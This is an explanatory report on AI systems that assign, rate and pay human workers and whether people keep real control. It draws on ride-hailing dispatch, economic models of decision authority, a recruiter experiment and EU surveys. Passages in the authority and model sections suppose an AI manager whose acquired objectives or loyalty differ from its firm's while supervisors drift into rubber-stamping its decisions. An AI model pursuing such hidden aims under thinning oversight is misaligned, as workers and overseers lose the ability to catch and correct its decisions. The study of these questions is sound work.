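# When AI Makes the Decisions and People Do the Work: How Such Arrangements Function and Whether Humans Can Control Them

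## Background: separating the work from the decisions

In ride-hailing, software decides which driver gets which trip, and a person drives the car. This is the best-known case of algorithmic management, the use of software to do part or all of what human managers did. People still do the work, but software decides what they do next and often what they earn. An AI system that assigns, evaluates, rewards or disciplines human workers is an AI manager. Other people usually own the system, supervise it or are legally responsible for it. Whether they control it, or only hold the titles that used to go with control, depends on details of how the work is run, most of which are present in a single trip.

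### One trip

When a passenger requests a ride, Uber's system waits a few seconds while requests and free drivers accumulate, then pairs the whole batch to reduce the average wait, according to Uber's *Matching riders with drivers*. The company gives an example with two cars and two passengers. If the first passenger to ask gets the closest car, one passenger waits 2 minutes and the other 9. If the system pairs everyone at once, both wait 4 minutes, and the total falls from 11 minutes to 8. One passenger waits two minutes longer so that the other can wait five minutes less, and neither the passengers nor the drivers have any part in that trade-off.

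The driver then receives an offer. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues interviewed 21 Uber and Lyft drivers for *Working with Machines* (2015). At the time, drivers had about 15 seconds to accept and could refuse only by letting the time run out. A driver with a low acceptance rate and low passenger ratings risked a review or removal from the platform. Platforms also plan around refusals. *Non-Exclusive Notifications for Ride-Hailing at Lyft I* (2026) describes sending one request to several drivers at once and giving the trip either to the first who accepts or to the highest-scoring driver among those who accept. If a driver cancels after accepting, Uber tries to find another. A driver's refusal therefore mostly affects who makes the trip and rarely decides whether it happens.

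### Five functions

A job of this kind has five functions: setting the goal, choosing the action, giving the instruction, carrying it out, and checking the result. In dispatch, the company's managers set the goal, which combines shorter average waits with the company's intended earnings. Software chooses the driver and sends the offer, and the driver does the job.

Checking is harder to place because it can apply to either the worker or the decision. Passenger ratings check the worker, and so does software that tracks how many offers a driver accepts. Checking the decision is called verification, which means finding out whether an AI's output or decision is what somebody wanted. Drivers are in a poor position to do this. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) describes how Uber sets both the passenger's fare and the driver's pay, which have varied independently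 of each other in London since early 2023. The app does not show drivers the fare, and the company bars them from asking passengers about it. Since December 2024 drivers have seen a weekly average of Uber's cut, but no figure for each trip. To learn how Uber divided the money, the researchers had to pool records of 1.5 million trips, which 258 drivers had obtained through legal data-access requests. Uber's share reached 50% on some of those trips.

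Economists divided up decisions in a similar way long before this software existed. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, distinguish initiation (generating proposals), ratification (choosing which proposals go ahead), implementation and monitoring. They group initiation and implementation as "decision management", and ratification and monitoring as "decision control". In the five-part scheme, ratification is part of choosing the action, since a person who can approve or reject a proposal holds part of the choice.

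Fama and Jensen argue that when the people who manage decisions do not bear the financial consequences, an organisation protects its owners by giving decision control to others. Small firms can do without this separation because their decision-makers can own the business and pay for their own mistakes. An AI system has no wages to lose and no stake in the firm, so this alternative is not available for it. If they are right, even a corner shop with an AI manager needs somebody else to ratify and monitor its decisions.

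### Roles and authority

An economic role is a paid function that a person performs, such as worker, supervisor, legal employer or owner. Decision authority is the power to settle what people will do, as opposed to advising on it or carrying it out. A role may carry little authority, and authority is always limited. In the economist Herbert Simon's account, which *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) takes as its starting point, a worker accepts a boss's choices only while they stay inside the worker's "area of acceptance". A driver who lets an offer of work lapse, for example, is turning down a choice that falls outside that area.

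Aghion and Tirole's own contribution is to split authority in two. Formal authority is the recognised right to decide. Real authority is effective control over the decision, and it usually lies with whoever has the information. A superior can always reverse a subordinate. But a superior who knows little about the options, facing a subordinate who knows a great deal, risks replacing a decent proposal with a worse one, and so does better to approve what comes up. The subordinate then has real authority without any formal right to it. Overload has this effect, and so does urgency, because both leave the superior less time to learn. Their everyday example is the company whose shareholders barely control the board, whose board may be under the sway of top executives, who in turn often rubber-stamp the projects of their divisions. (The paper also turns this into a formal model of how much effort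 each side puts into finding things out.)

They were writing about people, but their description also fits a supervisor who sees a summary on a screen while an AI system has processed every message, order and timesheet. It makes sense for an uninformed superior to defer only if the two parties want roughly the same thing, and that is harder to rely on when one of them is an AI. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that developers train AI agents to pursue objectives but cannot be sure which objectives the agents have acquired. A supervisor of an AI may therefore be under as much pressure as any overloaded executive to rubber-stamp decisions, with less reason to think that doing so is safe.

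Human oversight, which some laws now require, means deliberate monitoring of an AI system by people who can intervene. They intervene by overriding the system, which means stopping, changing or reversing one of its decisions. Someone who can monitor the system but not override it does not provide oversight, even if oversight is in their job description.

### Four arrangements

The five functions make it possible to set out the main ways of combining AI decisions with human work.

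| Arrangement | Setting the goal | Choosing the action | Giving the instruction | Carrying it out | Checking the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advises and a human decides | Human | Human, with an AI suggestion in view | Human | Human | Human |
| AI decides and a human approves | Human | AI proposes; human accepts or refuses | Human, or AI after approval | Human | Human, mainly before the action |
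| AI decides and humans carry it out | Human managers | AI | AI | Human workers | Software and customers check the workers; human managers check the software, if anyone does |
| AI runs operations under human owners | Owners set the broad aim; AI sets the steps towards it | AI | AI | Human workers, with AI doing the screen work | AI checks the workers; owners check the AI |

Human workers appear under "carrying it out" in every row, so the fact that people do the work reveals nothing about who decides.

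Real workplaces fit the rows loosely. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers who used AI systems in healthcare, finance and management. The doctors fit the first row, since software flagged a possible bleed on a scan and a radiologist made the decision. The banks were closer to the third row. An automated system approved or refused loans and employees told the customers, but they also had to defend the decision in person, often without knowing the reasons for it. At a multinational chain, software assigned the crew to their stations, and a person visited once a week to check that the crew was following the system.

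A recruiting director described the case that fits the table least well. Formally, the AI only recommended candidates and the team decided, which belongs in the first row. In practice, the team started from the recommendation, and "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending," so real authority had moved most of the way to the third row. Lee, Lee and Mutlu call it an "accountability-authority asymmetry" when workers still answer for outcomes although authority over those outcomes has moved partly or fully to the AI. The management group had only five interviewees, so the study is evidence that such drift happens but not of how common it is.

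Nothing guarantees that a human comes last in the chain. Hadfield and Koh discuss a model in which each decision-maker may correct earlier errors or introduce new ones. Whoever has the highest ratio of the probability of correcting an error to the probability of introducing one should go last. In 2025 they thought this would probably be a human, but that further progress in AI could reverse the order or leave people out altogether. On this reasoning, human approval lasts only while humans have the better ratio, unless someone keeps it for another reason and accepts worse results.

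### From supervising machines to working for them

Research on how people oversee automated systems began with machines that did not direct workers. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) reported on a US National Research Council workshop about aircraft, power stations and similar systems, in which a computer ran the process and a person set its targets, watched it and adjusted it from time to time. This arrangement was called supervisory control, by analogy with a manager who gives staff general directives and receives summaries back. In a repeating cycle, the human supervisor planned, instructed the computer, monitored it, intervened where necessary and learned for the next round. The simplest kind of intervention was a lift operator pressing the "door open" button because a passenger was coming.

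The person was responsible for every step in that cycle, leaving only the execution to the machine. Even so, the workshop's participants noted that a supervisor could not be aware of everything happening in a complex system at once, and might not be able to take in all the relevant factors even with full access to them. They also noted that operators act on how trustworthy a system seems, which may differ from how trustworthy it is.

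Algorithmic management reversed this arrangement by putting the computer in the supervisor's place and leaving the person to carry out the work. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues named the practice in their 2015 study of drivers. Their definition covers both the software that takes on managerial functions and the institutional devices that support it. They matched three features of ride-hailing apps to parts of a manager's job: assigning trips to making decisions, the map of high-price areas to passing on information, and ratings to evaluating staff. They used ride-hailing as a test case and noted that software already allocated or evaluated the work of others, including warehouse workers, Starbucks baristas and UPS delivery staff.

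The software's biggest change was to let a few human managers in each city oversee hundreds or thousands of drivers. Rosenblat and Hwang (2016) cite Uber's count of more than 450,000 drivers using its app each month, across 68 countries, as of April of that year. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, this is an enormous span of control. As they would predict, managers lost real authority, because no city manager could have looked into more than a tiny fraction of the decisions made in the company's name.

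Dispatch software chooses among a fixed set of options to improve a quantity someone has defined. An AI agent, a system that plans and takes many steps towards a goal with little human direction, starts with a much vaguer goal. Hadfield and Koh borrow the example of an agent told to make a million dollars on a retail web platform, starting from $100,000. The agent then has to set most of the goals that matter day to day, such as what to sell, whom to hire and how strict to be about lateness. By 2026 such agents were hiring and directing people. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee* (Barmann, 2026) reported that the AI manager of Andon Market, a San Francisco shop, decided that August to dismiss a worker. Humans reviewed and carried out the decision, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026).

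AI can take over decisions before it takes over physical work because making decisions and giving instructions involve working with information. An agent can do that by typing, clicking and scrolling, as an office manager does, while stocking a shelf takes a machine that can handle objects in an untidy room. This is consistent with estimates of which jobs AI could affect, which *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) found converge on high-wage occupations, though AI won't necessarily replace the people in those jobs.

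### Control or a title

An organisation chart shows who has formal authority over an AI manager, but real authority is much harder to observe. A supervisor who studies every proposal and agrees with it leaves the same record as one who approves everything without reading it, so a low number of overrides does not distinguish between them.

Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) argue in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* that human approval is substantive only when the person approving can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, request further checks, and actually override the recommendation or pass it to someone higher up. Otherwise the checkpoint risks becoming "ceremonial", and the person may be blamed for outcomes they had no power over. The paper is about research teams, but these conditions are not specific to science. The authors add that whoever selects the options can shape a decision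 without having the right to approve it, and that explanations and confidence scores have not reliably made humans and AI perform better together.

These conditions concern what a person is in a position to do. We need evidence to know whether people actually do it when a queue of decisions is waiting and the system is usually right. To assess any of the four arrangements, we should therefore ask whether someone would notice a bad decision by the AI before it mattered, and whether that person's refusal would change what the workers did next.

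## How decision rights are divided, and what that does to human effort

Noticing a bad decision takes work. A manager has to read the applications to find out whether software has picked the wrong person for a job, and is more likely to read them if doing so could change the outcome. When an organisation moves the final decision from people to an AI, it therefore also changes how much those people will know about later decisions. Economists modelled this long before AI managers existed, and their model needs only small changes to apply to AI managers.

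### Why a boss might give up the last word

In Aghion and Tirole's formal model, a boss and a subordinate can carry out one project from a list, or none. The projects look alike at first, and some are so bad that doing nothing is better than picking blindly. Both people can investigate, which takes effort. Each either learns what every project is worth or learns nothing, and the probability of learning is e for the subordinate and E for the boss. The person without formal authority then shares as much information as he or she wants to, and the person with formal authority chooses.

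A boss who keeps the authority to choose projects will overrule her subordinate whenever she has done her own research and prefers another project. He does less research because he can foresee that it would then be wasted. If she gives him authority that she cannot take back, he works harder, but he also picks the project that suits him best, which may not suit her best. Aghion and Tirole describe this as a trade-off between the subordinate's initiative and the boss's loss of control. To isolate it, they assume that the subordinate does not respond to money.

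An overloaded boss gets some of that initiative without giving up the right to decide, because her subordinates can expect to get their way more often. Aghion and Tirole conclude that, in a sense, the best organisations always have overloaded superiors. An AI manager isn't overloaded, because software can examine every case at little extra cost. People working under it lose the freedom that an overloaded human boss would have left them, so they have less reason to find things out for themselves.

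### Putting an AI in the boss's place

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, replace the boss's own research with an AI that does it for free. The firm then decides whether an employee or the AI has the final say. One of their examples is hiring, so suppose that the "projects" are job applicants and the employee is a hiring manager. The model has these symbols:

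- B is what the firm gains from the applicant who is best for the firm, and b is what the manager personally gains from the applicant he or she likes best.
- α is the fraction of B that the firm still gets if it hires the manager's favourite. β is the fraction of b that the manager still gets if the job goes to the firm's favourite. Both are above 0 and at most 1, and when both equal 1 there is no conflict of interest.
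- E is the probability that the AI learns the value of every applicant. Everyone knows E in advance.
- e is the probability that the manager learns the same thing. It stands for the manager's effort, which costs the manager g(e), and each extra bit of effort costs more than the last.

First, the firm gives authority to either the manager or the AI. The manager then chooses how much effort to put in. Next, the one without authority reports some or all of what it has found, in a form the other can verify, and the one with authority makes the choice. If neither has learned anything, the post stays empty and everyone gets zero.

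| | Manager decides | AI decides |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's payoff | eαB + (1−e)EB | EB + (1−E)eαB |
| Manager's payoff | eb + (1−e)Eβb − g(e) | Eβb + (1−E)eb − g(e) |
| Manager's effort | (1−Eβ)b = g′(e) | (1−E)b = g′(e) |

When the manager decides, the manager knows the applicants with probability e and hires a favourite, which gives the firm αB. If only the AI has information about them, the manager accepts its recommendation, because the manager's payoff from it, βb, is better than an empty post. When the AI decides, its choice goes through with probability E, whatever the manager knows, so the manager's research matters only in the remaining cases.

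The last row follows from the manager's payoffs. A manager keeps working until the burden of a little more effort, g′(e), equals the expected gain from it. For a manager who decides, knowing the applicants is worth b and relying on the AI is worth Eβb on average, so the gain from knowing them is (1−Eβ)b. A manager without authority gains b only if the AI has learned nothing, so the average gain is (1−E)b. Since β is at most 1, a manager with authority never makes less effort than one without it. Both gains shrink as E rises, so a better AI reduces human effort under either arrangement.

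### A worked example

Let g(e) = e²/2, so g′(e) = e, and let B = b = 1, α = 0.9 and β = 0.5. The firm then gains nearly as much from the manager's favourite as from its own, while the manager cares a lot about which is chosen. The manager's effort is 1 − 0.5E if the manager decides and 1 − E if the AI does. The firm's payoff is therefore 0.9 − 0.45E + 0.5E² under the manager and 0.9 − 0.8E + 0.9E² under the AI. The AI's advantage is 0.4E² − 0.35E, which is negative for E between 0 and 0.875.

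| E | Effort if manager decides | Effort if AI decides | Firm's payoff if manager decides | Firm's payoff if AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.800 | 0.725 |
| 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.844 | 0.806 |
| 0.875 | 0.5625 | 0.125 | 0.889 | 0.889 |
| 0.95 | 0.525 | 0.05 | 0.924 | 0.952 |

At E = 0.875, the firm is indifferent between keeping and handing over authority, so it hands over authority as soon as the AI improves any further. The manager's effort then drops from about 0.56 to 0.125, so the manager knows the applicants only one time in eight instead of more than half the time, although the AI has hardly changed. The firm's payoff is the same on both sides of the switch, so the change would not show up in its results. The manager's payoff falls from about 0.60 to 0.45, but the firm has no reason to take this into account.

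(Athey and colleagues also print a condition for a family of cost functions that includes this one, but it has the ratio of the two effort levels upside down. Taken literally, it would give the AI authority at every value of E in this example, which contradicts their own payoffs.)

### When a firm would choose a weaker AI

In the table, the firm does worse with an AI that works half the time than with none. Without an AI, this manager always learns everything and the firm gets 0.9. A mediocre AI leads the manager to put in less effort, and the firm loses more from this than it gains from the AI. The firm would be better off without the AI until E passes about 0.89.

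The result is this stark only because the manager would otherwise be perfectly diligent. If b is 0.5 instead of 1, a manager working alone learns the applicants' values only half the time, and the firm then gains from every improvement in the AI. The switch still comes at 0.875, because halving b halves the manager's effort under both arrangements. Athey and colleagues show more generally that the firm always wants the better AI if its interests are far enough from the employee's, or if effort does not react too strongly to the AI's quality. A weaker AI can be better for the firm when human effort is valuable and easily discouraged.

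They sort AI systems into four types, according to who decides and whether the firm wants the best system it could have.

| Type | Who decides | What the firm wants | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement AI | AI | The most reliable system | The AI is close to perfect, so human effort hardly matters |
| Unreliable AI | AI | A less reliable system than it could build | The AI is strong and employees' interests differ from the firm's, but their effort is still useful when the AI fails and responds strongly to incentives |
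| Augmentation AI | Human | The most reliable system | The AI is fairly weak, employees want much the same as the firm, and a better AI hardly discourages them |
| Antagonistic AI | Human | A system whose choices the employee dislikes | The AI is fairly weak, employees want much the same as the firm, and a better AI discourages them a lot |

Antagonistic AI arises in an extension of the model that allows the AI to be biased. When the AI has learned the applicants' values, it recommends the firm's favourite only with probability μ. Otherwise it recommends an applicant whom the firm values less than the manager's favourite and the manager values less than the firm's favourite. This gives a manager with authority more reason to avoid depending on the AI.

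If E = 0.5 in the worked example and one recommendation in five is for an applicant worth 0.5 to the firm and nothing to the manager, effort rises from 0.75 to 0.80 and the firm's payoff rises from 0.80 to 0.81. Making some of the recommendations worse therefore leaves the firm slightly better off, though still worse off than with no AI.

Athey gives a less contrived example in Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* (2020). Some hiring managers prefer people who look like them, and an AI trained on their past decisions will copy that preference and keep them content. An unbiased AI would annoy them, so they would read every application to argue for the person they wanted. The firm would get their effort along with their bias. If it let the AI overrule them, it would remove the bias but leave the managers unmotivated.

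### What the model leaves out

Except in the bias extension, the AI in this model is never confidently wrong, because it either knows the value of every option or knows that it has learned nothing. In the extension, everyone knows how often its recommendations are bad. Managers therefore put effort into finding good options and none into checking the AI for mistakes, so the model leaves out human oversight in the usual sense. If a real AI can be wrong without any warning sign, the payoffs understate the harm done when effort falls from 0.56 to 0.125, because the people who might have caught the error have mostly stopped looking.

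The model also assumes that the AI is loyal to the firm. Developers cannot guarantee this, partly because, as Hadfield and Koh note, an AI's objective, like a contract, can never cover every situation. Even a small shortfall in loyalty can change who should hold authority. Suppose the AI's chosen applicant is worth only 0.9 to the firm, the same as the manager's favourite, and nothing else in the worked example changes. The firm then does better by leaving authority with the manager at every value of E between 0 and 1. The case for handing over authority at 0.875 depended entirely on the AI's loyalty, and a firm that wrongly believed the AI was loyal would still hand over authority.

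Dell'Acqua's model in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* allows for an AI that misleads people. A recruiter has to judge whether a candidate is good and gets a signal between 0 and 1 from a machine. The recruiter can accept what the signal suggests, or investigate at a cost C and learn the right answer for certain. Investigating is worthwhile only if the probability that the candidate is good, given the signal, lies between C and 1 − C.

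Suppose that half of all candidates are good, investigating costs 0.05, and the signal is 0.9. If the machine has a moderate precision of 2 in Dell'Acqua's formula, the candidate has a 90% chance of being good, so the recruiter investigates and makes the right decision. At a precision of 3, the chance rises to 98.8%, so the recruiter accepts the candidate without investigating and is wrong about once in 80 such cases. The better machine leads to errors because its advice is good enough that checking it isn't worthwhile. Dell'Acqua argues that, across all signals, decisions are perfect when the machine is useless or flawless and imperfect in between.

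### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua then tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, each of whom assessed 44 applications for a software engineering job. The recruiters judged whether each applicant's mathematical ability was above a certain level. Because the applications came from an international survey of adults that included a maths test, Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, $40.25 on average, plus up to $20 for accuracy.

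Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work with no AI, an AI that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, or one that was almost always right. He told them how accurate their AI was and let them practise on the first 12 applications, eight of them with the AI's help. The results come from the other 32 applications and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

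| AI's accuracy | How often recruiters followed it | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72% | 20 |
| 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Over 99% | 85% | 85% | 19 |

(The figures for recruiters with an AI are adjusted for differences in their backgrounds.)

The clearest difference was in time: recruiters with the 75% AI spent over ten seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance. But the two groups clicked on about the same amount of information. There is much less evidence that the weaker AI led to better decisions. On the yes-or-no decision, the groups were one percentage point apart, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The gap was borderline significant only on a ten-point score that also included recruiters' confidence (p = 0.06, or 0.05 after further adjustments). More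 experienced recruiters accounted for most of the weaker AI's benefit.

Some of the results do not fit the theory. In both models, people should work hardest when they have no AI. In the experiment, recruiters with the 85% AI took about as long as those working alone, while the weaker AI made people slow down. Dell'Acqua's model also assumes that a person who investigates gets the right answer, but recruiters working alone were wrong 28% of the time.

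Recruiters with the 85% accurate AI could have roughly matched its accuracy by following every recommendation, but they were right only 74% of the time. Departing from its advice made them less accurate overall, so over-reliance does not explain the accuracy figures either.

Popular accounts have overstated the finding. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes Ethan Mollick's claim in *Co-Intelligence* that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none. The experiment does not support the comparison with having no AI, since recruiters with the 85% AI scored slightly higher than those without one.

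Dell'Acqua also cites a study of restaurant inspections by Glaeser and colleagues (2021), in which using an algorithm helped but a more sophisticated one brought no further benefit. Dell'Acqua suggests that inspectors may have stopped paying attention, but the same result could occur if they often overrode the better algorithm.

In all four groups the recruiter made the final decision, so the experiment tests only how people respond to a better AI while they keep their authority. It does not test Athey and colleagues' prediction that effort falls sharply when people lose that authority.

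### Who should go last

If recruiters can turn recommendations that are 85% accurate into decisions that are 74% accurate, perhaps they should not make the final decision. Zhong (2025), in *Optimal Integration*, derives the rule that the last person or system in a decision chain should be the one that corrects the most errors for each one it introduces.

Suppose, for example, that 20% of the decisions entering a chain are wrong. Reviewer A corrects 80% of the wrong decisions it sees but spoils 10% of the right ones. Reviewer B corrects only 50% but spoils just 2%. If A goes first, it cuts the error rate from 20% to 12%, and B then cuts it to 7.8%. If B goes first, the rate falls to 11.6%, and A then lowers it only to 11.2%, because there are few errors left to correct and many right decisions to spoil. B should therefore go last, since its correction rate is 25 times its spoiling rate and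 A's is only 8 times.

In the better order, A removes more errors than B. This matches another of Zhong's results, that the final stage may not reduce error the most even though it has the best ratio. Its main job is to avoid creating new mistakes. So a supervisor who approves an AI's decisions at the end of the day could be doing the job well while changing very little, and one who changes a lot may be making things worse.

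People's position in the chain also affects how hard they try. According to *Optimal Integration*, people make more effort at later stages, where they concentrate on avoiding new errors, than at earlier stages, where they concentrate on correcting existing ones. Athey and colleagues likewise find that people do more when they have the final say. Error rates measured while a person goes last could therefore understate the harm of moving that person to an earlier stage. Even so, Zhong concludes that generative AI is more likely than earlier technology to become the final decision-maker, which reduces human effort but risks letting invented information through.

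### Passing up only the hard problems

Few organisations have time for everybody to look at every decision, so workers commonly handle what they can and pass the rest upwards. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) builds on a model of this arrangement that the economist Luis Garicano introduced in 2000. Problems range in difficulty from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely. A worker with knowledge z can solve any problem up to difficulty z, and takes the others to a more knowledgeable "solver". Each question takes up a fraction h of the solver's working time, whether or not the solver knows the answer.

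A worker with knowledge z needs help with a share 1 − z of problems, so one solver can serve 1/(h(1−z)) workers. If h = 0.1 and z = 0.8, each worker asks about one problem in five, the solver has time for ten questions, and one solver serves 50 workers. If the solver can handle 95% of all problems, the team solves 47.5 out of every 50. If all 51 people worked alone, they would solve about 41. More knowledgeable workers ask fewer questions, so raising z to 0.9 doubles the number of workers one solver can serve to 100. Ide and Talamàs quote Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, describing his work in a similar role: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions."

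The solver in this example never sees four out of five problems. This is harmless in the model because workers always know when they cannot solve a problem. An AI agent doing the routine work might not recognise when it cannot solve one, and a human who handled only the cases it escalated would then miss the errors the agent had not detected.

### Who ends up in which role

Ide and Talamàs add AI agents to this economy, all with the same level of knowledge. Firms can run them as workers, as solvers or on their own. There is more computing power than people could work alongside, so human time is the scarce resource. Firms compete, and people take whichever role pays best.

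The outcome depends on how the AI's knowledge compares with that of existing human workers and solvers. If the AI knows about as much as a worker, routine work becomes cheap. More workers, human or AI, then need help, so the most knowledgeable human workers become solvers. If the AI knows as much as a solver, expert help becomes cheap, firms want more workers to use it, and the least knowledgeable human solvers move down into routine work.

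In one illustration, people's knowledge ranges evenly from 0 to 1 and h is 0.5. Without AI, about 76% of people would be workers and 24% solvers. With AI, no human worker knows more than the AI and no human solver knows less. If the AI's knowledge is 0.425, therefore, at most 42.5% of people can be workers. If its knowledge is 0.85, at most 15% can be solvers. As its knowledge approaches 1, the AI has almost nobody to whom it could usefully refer a problem.

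With a knowledgeable AI, many people do routine work and take difficult problems to the AI, while a small group of experts helps AI workers with problems the AI cannot solve. The people who take problems to the AI are not necessarily badly paid. When h is 0.1, a worker with knowledge 0.8 would earn 0.8 alone and about 0.93 with help from an AI with knowledge 0.95. Because computing power is plentiful, firms compete for human workers, and most of the gain goes to wages. People whose knowledge exactly matches the AI's are always worse off.

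All this assumes more work than people and AI together can handle. In an extension where computing power exceeds the available work, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed, and those who keep their jobs deal only with problems it cannot solve.

An AI that can only give advice cannot compete with people for routine work. Compared with an autonomous AI, it leaves the least knowledgeable people better off and the most knowledgeable worse off. Total output is also lower because some computing power goes unused. A regulator who required AI to stay in an advisory role would therefore increase equality but reduce output.

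The evidence for these movements is only suggestive so far. Ide and Talamàs cite a 2022 survey in which lawyers working on mergers said that automated document review had let junior staff take on more complex work. They also cite research showing that, after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, job postings fell for office roles requiring little knowledge and rose for executives. Both findings are consistent with an AI at the level of a worker. In a country where fewer people have specialised knowledge, the same AI could count as advanced and push people in the opposite direction.

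However, knowledge can rarely be ranked on a single scale. *The Turing Valley* (2024) describes an economy in which AI knows more than people in one area and less in another. A hierarchy can then combine their knowledge to solve problems that neither could solve alone. For example, a shop's AI may be better at forecasting demand and its staff better at calming angry customers, so it would make sense for each to refer some problems to the other.

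In these models, a solver answers questions but does not give orders, set pay or dismiss anyone. Greater knowledge can give a person or an AI real authority over difficult cases, but the models do not settle who has the formal right to decide them. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) explicitly leaves decision rights and accountability out of its model of AI in hierarchies and compares only costs, including the cost of risk. In its basic version, whichever person or AI can do a task most cheaply gets all of it. If that is the AI, people keep a share of the task only where a separate rule requires it.

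## How an AI manager directs, rates and pays people, and how they respond

In the models of Aghion and Tirole and of Athey and colleagues, people who lose authority put in less effort. Real workers can also dispute what a system has recorded about them, ignore its instructions, learn what its scoring software rewards, complain to someone who can change the system, or put up with it. Their choice affects oversight, because a supervisor responsible for thousands of decisions may hear about a bad one only when a worker objects.

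### The loop, and where workers can object

An AI manager observes the work, assigns tasks, scores performance and sets pay or penalties, then uses the results to adjust what it does next. Simpler software often handles some of these steps and leaves the rest to people.

Amazon's warehouses have most of the features of management by AI. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) is a two-year study of these warehouses, based on observation of workers' online communities and interviews with 16 workers. Handheld devices and barcodes on products and workers' badges are used to record each person's work. Software turns the record into a productivity rate, and workers have to keep up a set pace. In warehouses generally, managers use such scores as grounds for sanctions or dismissal.

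Workers can question the system's record of their work. Cheon and Erickson found that the labour the system tracked did not always match the labour people had put in, and that a human had to resolve the difference. A driver can refuse an assignment by letting the offer lapse, but an employee in the middle of a shift may have to refuse quietly. The warehouse workers had what they called "tricks" for this. A score is harder to challenge because the worker has to know what went into it. A penalty has usually taken effect by the time a worker objects, although some laws provide for a human review.

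At the last step, a worker would have to get the rules changed, which means finding a person with power over the system.

*Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) reports how many people encounter each step, based on a telephone survey of 70,316 people in all 27 EU countries in late 2024 and early 2025.

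| Step | What software does, with the share of EU workers affected | What a worker can question or refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Records working hours (37%) or entry and exit (36%) | A wrong record, if a human manager will correct it |
| Assign | Sets working times (24%), tasks (21%), instructions (10%) or pace (5%) | An assignment, openly if the job allows it and otherwise quietly |
| Score | Compares performance with benchmarks (12%) | The score, if the worker knows the criteria |
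| Pay or penalise | Gives rewards (13%) or cancels work because of ratings (7%) | The outcome, usually after the event |
| Adjust | Assigns later tasks according to customer ratings (4%) | The rules, if the worker can reach whoever sets them |

These averages vary widely between jobs. For example, customer ratings affect the tasks of 37% of hotel receptionists. People whose only digital tool at work is a mobile device are subject to an average of 1.62 of the eight management practices, compared with 0.95 for all workers. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues take this as a sign that the methods used by delivery and ride-hailing apps are spreading to ordinary jobs.

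### How common it is, and what it does to working conditions

Surveys of employers produce much higher figures. For *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, the OECD surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers. It found that 90% of American managers work for firms that use at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. A firm counted as a user if it had any of 15 kinds of tool, including software that collects data on workers without processing it.

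A firm can therefore count as a user even if most of its employees never deal with the software. Tools with more serious consequences are also less common. Across the six countries, 23% of firms used software to reward good performance and 14% used it to penalize poor performance.

Even surveys of workers give different figures. *A new world of work*, by Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, reports that a computer program allocates tasks for 16% of workers and determines working times for 10%, at least to some extent. The larger survey's figures are 21% and 24%, respectively. All of these surveys also count ordinary scheduling software that contains no AI, so they show how many people are managed by software, not how many have an AI manager in the full sense.

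The effects on working conditions look small on average. In the 27-country survey, the number of management practices a worker faces has a correlation of −0.05 with the worker's autonomy, so it accounts for about a quarter of one percent of the variation in autonomy. Its correlation with stress is 0.01. The strongest correlation, 0.07, is with working at night, and this may only reflect which industries use the software.

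Workers fare worse where several practices are combined. *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), the summary of the same survey by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, groups workers by the combination of monitoring and management they face. About 7%, mostly in industrial jobs and transport, have software that both tracks their physical location and directs their work. Another 2% face every main type of monitoring and management. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues found more stress and less autonomy in both groups. They found no clear harm among the 9%, mostly in offices, whose software monitors their computer activity and evaluates their performance.

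*Job quality and the platformisation of regular work* (2026), which uses the same data, links some of these combinations to lower autonomy and more intense work, but almost only in Central and Eastern Europe. Results in Western Europe were mostly neutral. The paper attributes the difference to labour market institutions, such as the rules and bargaining arrangements that limit what employers can do, though a survey taken at one time cannot prove this. Workplaces with a union had slightly more algorithmic management than others, so if institutions do protect workers, they probably change how employers use the software rather than keep it out.

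### Why people follow the system

Lee and colleagues describe in more detail what it is like to disagree with a workplace AI. Based on their interviews, they distinguish three roles an AI can have.

An AI assistant supports a worker who makes the decisions. The job of the doctors in the study included judging the software's output and overruling it. One radiologist wanted the software to warn him when poor scan quality made its findings less reliable, which would help him check them.

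When the AI acts as an arbiter, it makes the decision and a worker answers for it, as the bank employees did with loans. Two branch managers recalled customers who had gone bankrupt after medical costs or natural disasters, and thought the system had not taken these circumstances into account. The software gave the managers little opportunity to add this information or change the result, so what they knew about the customers mostly went unused.

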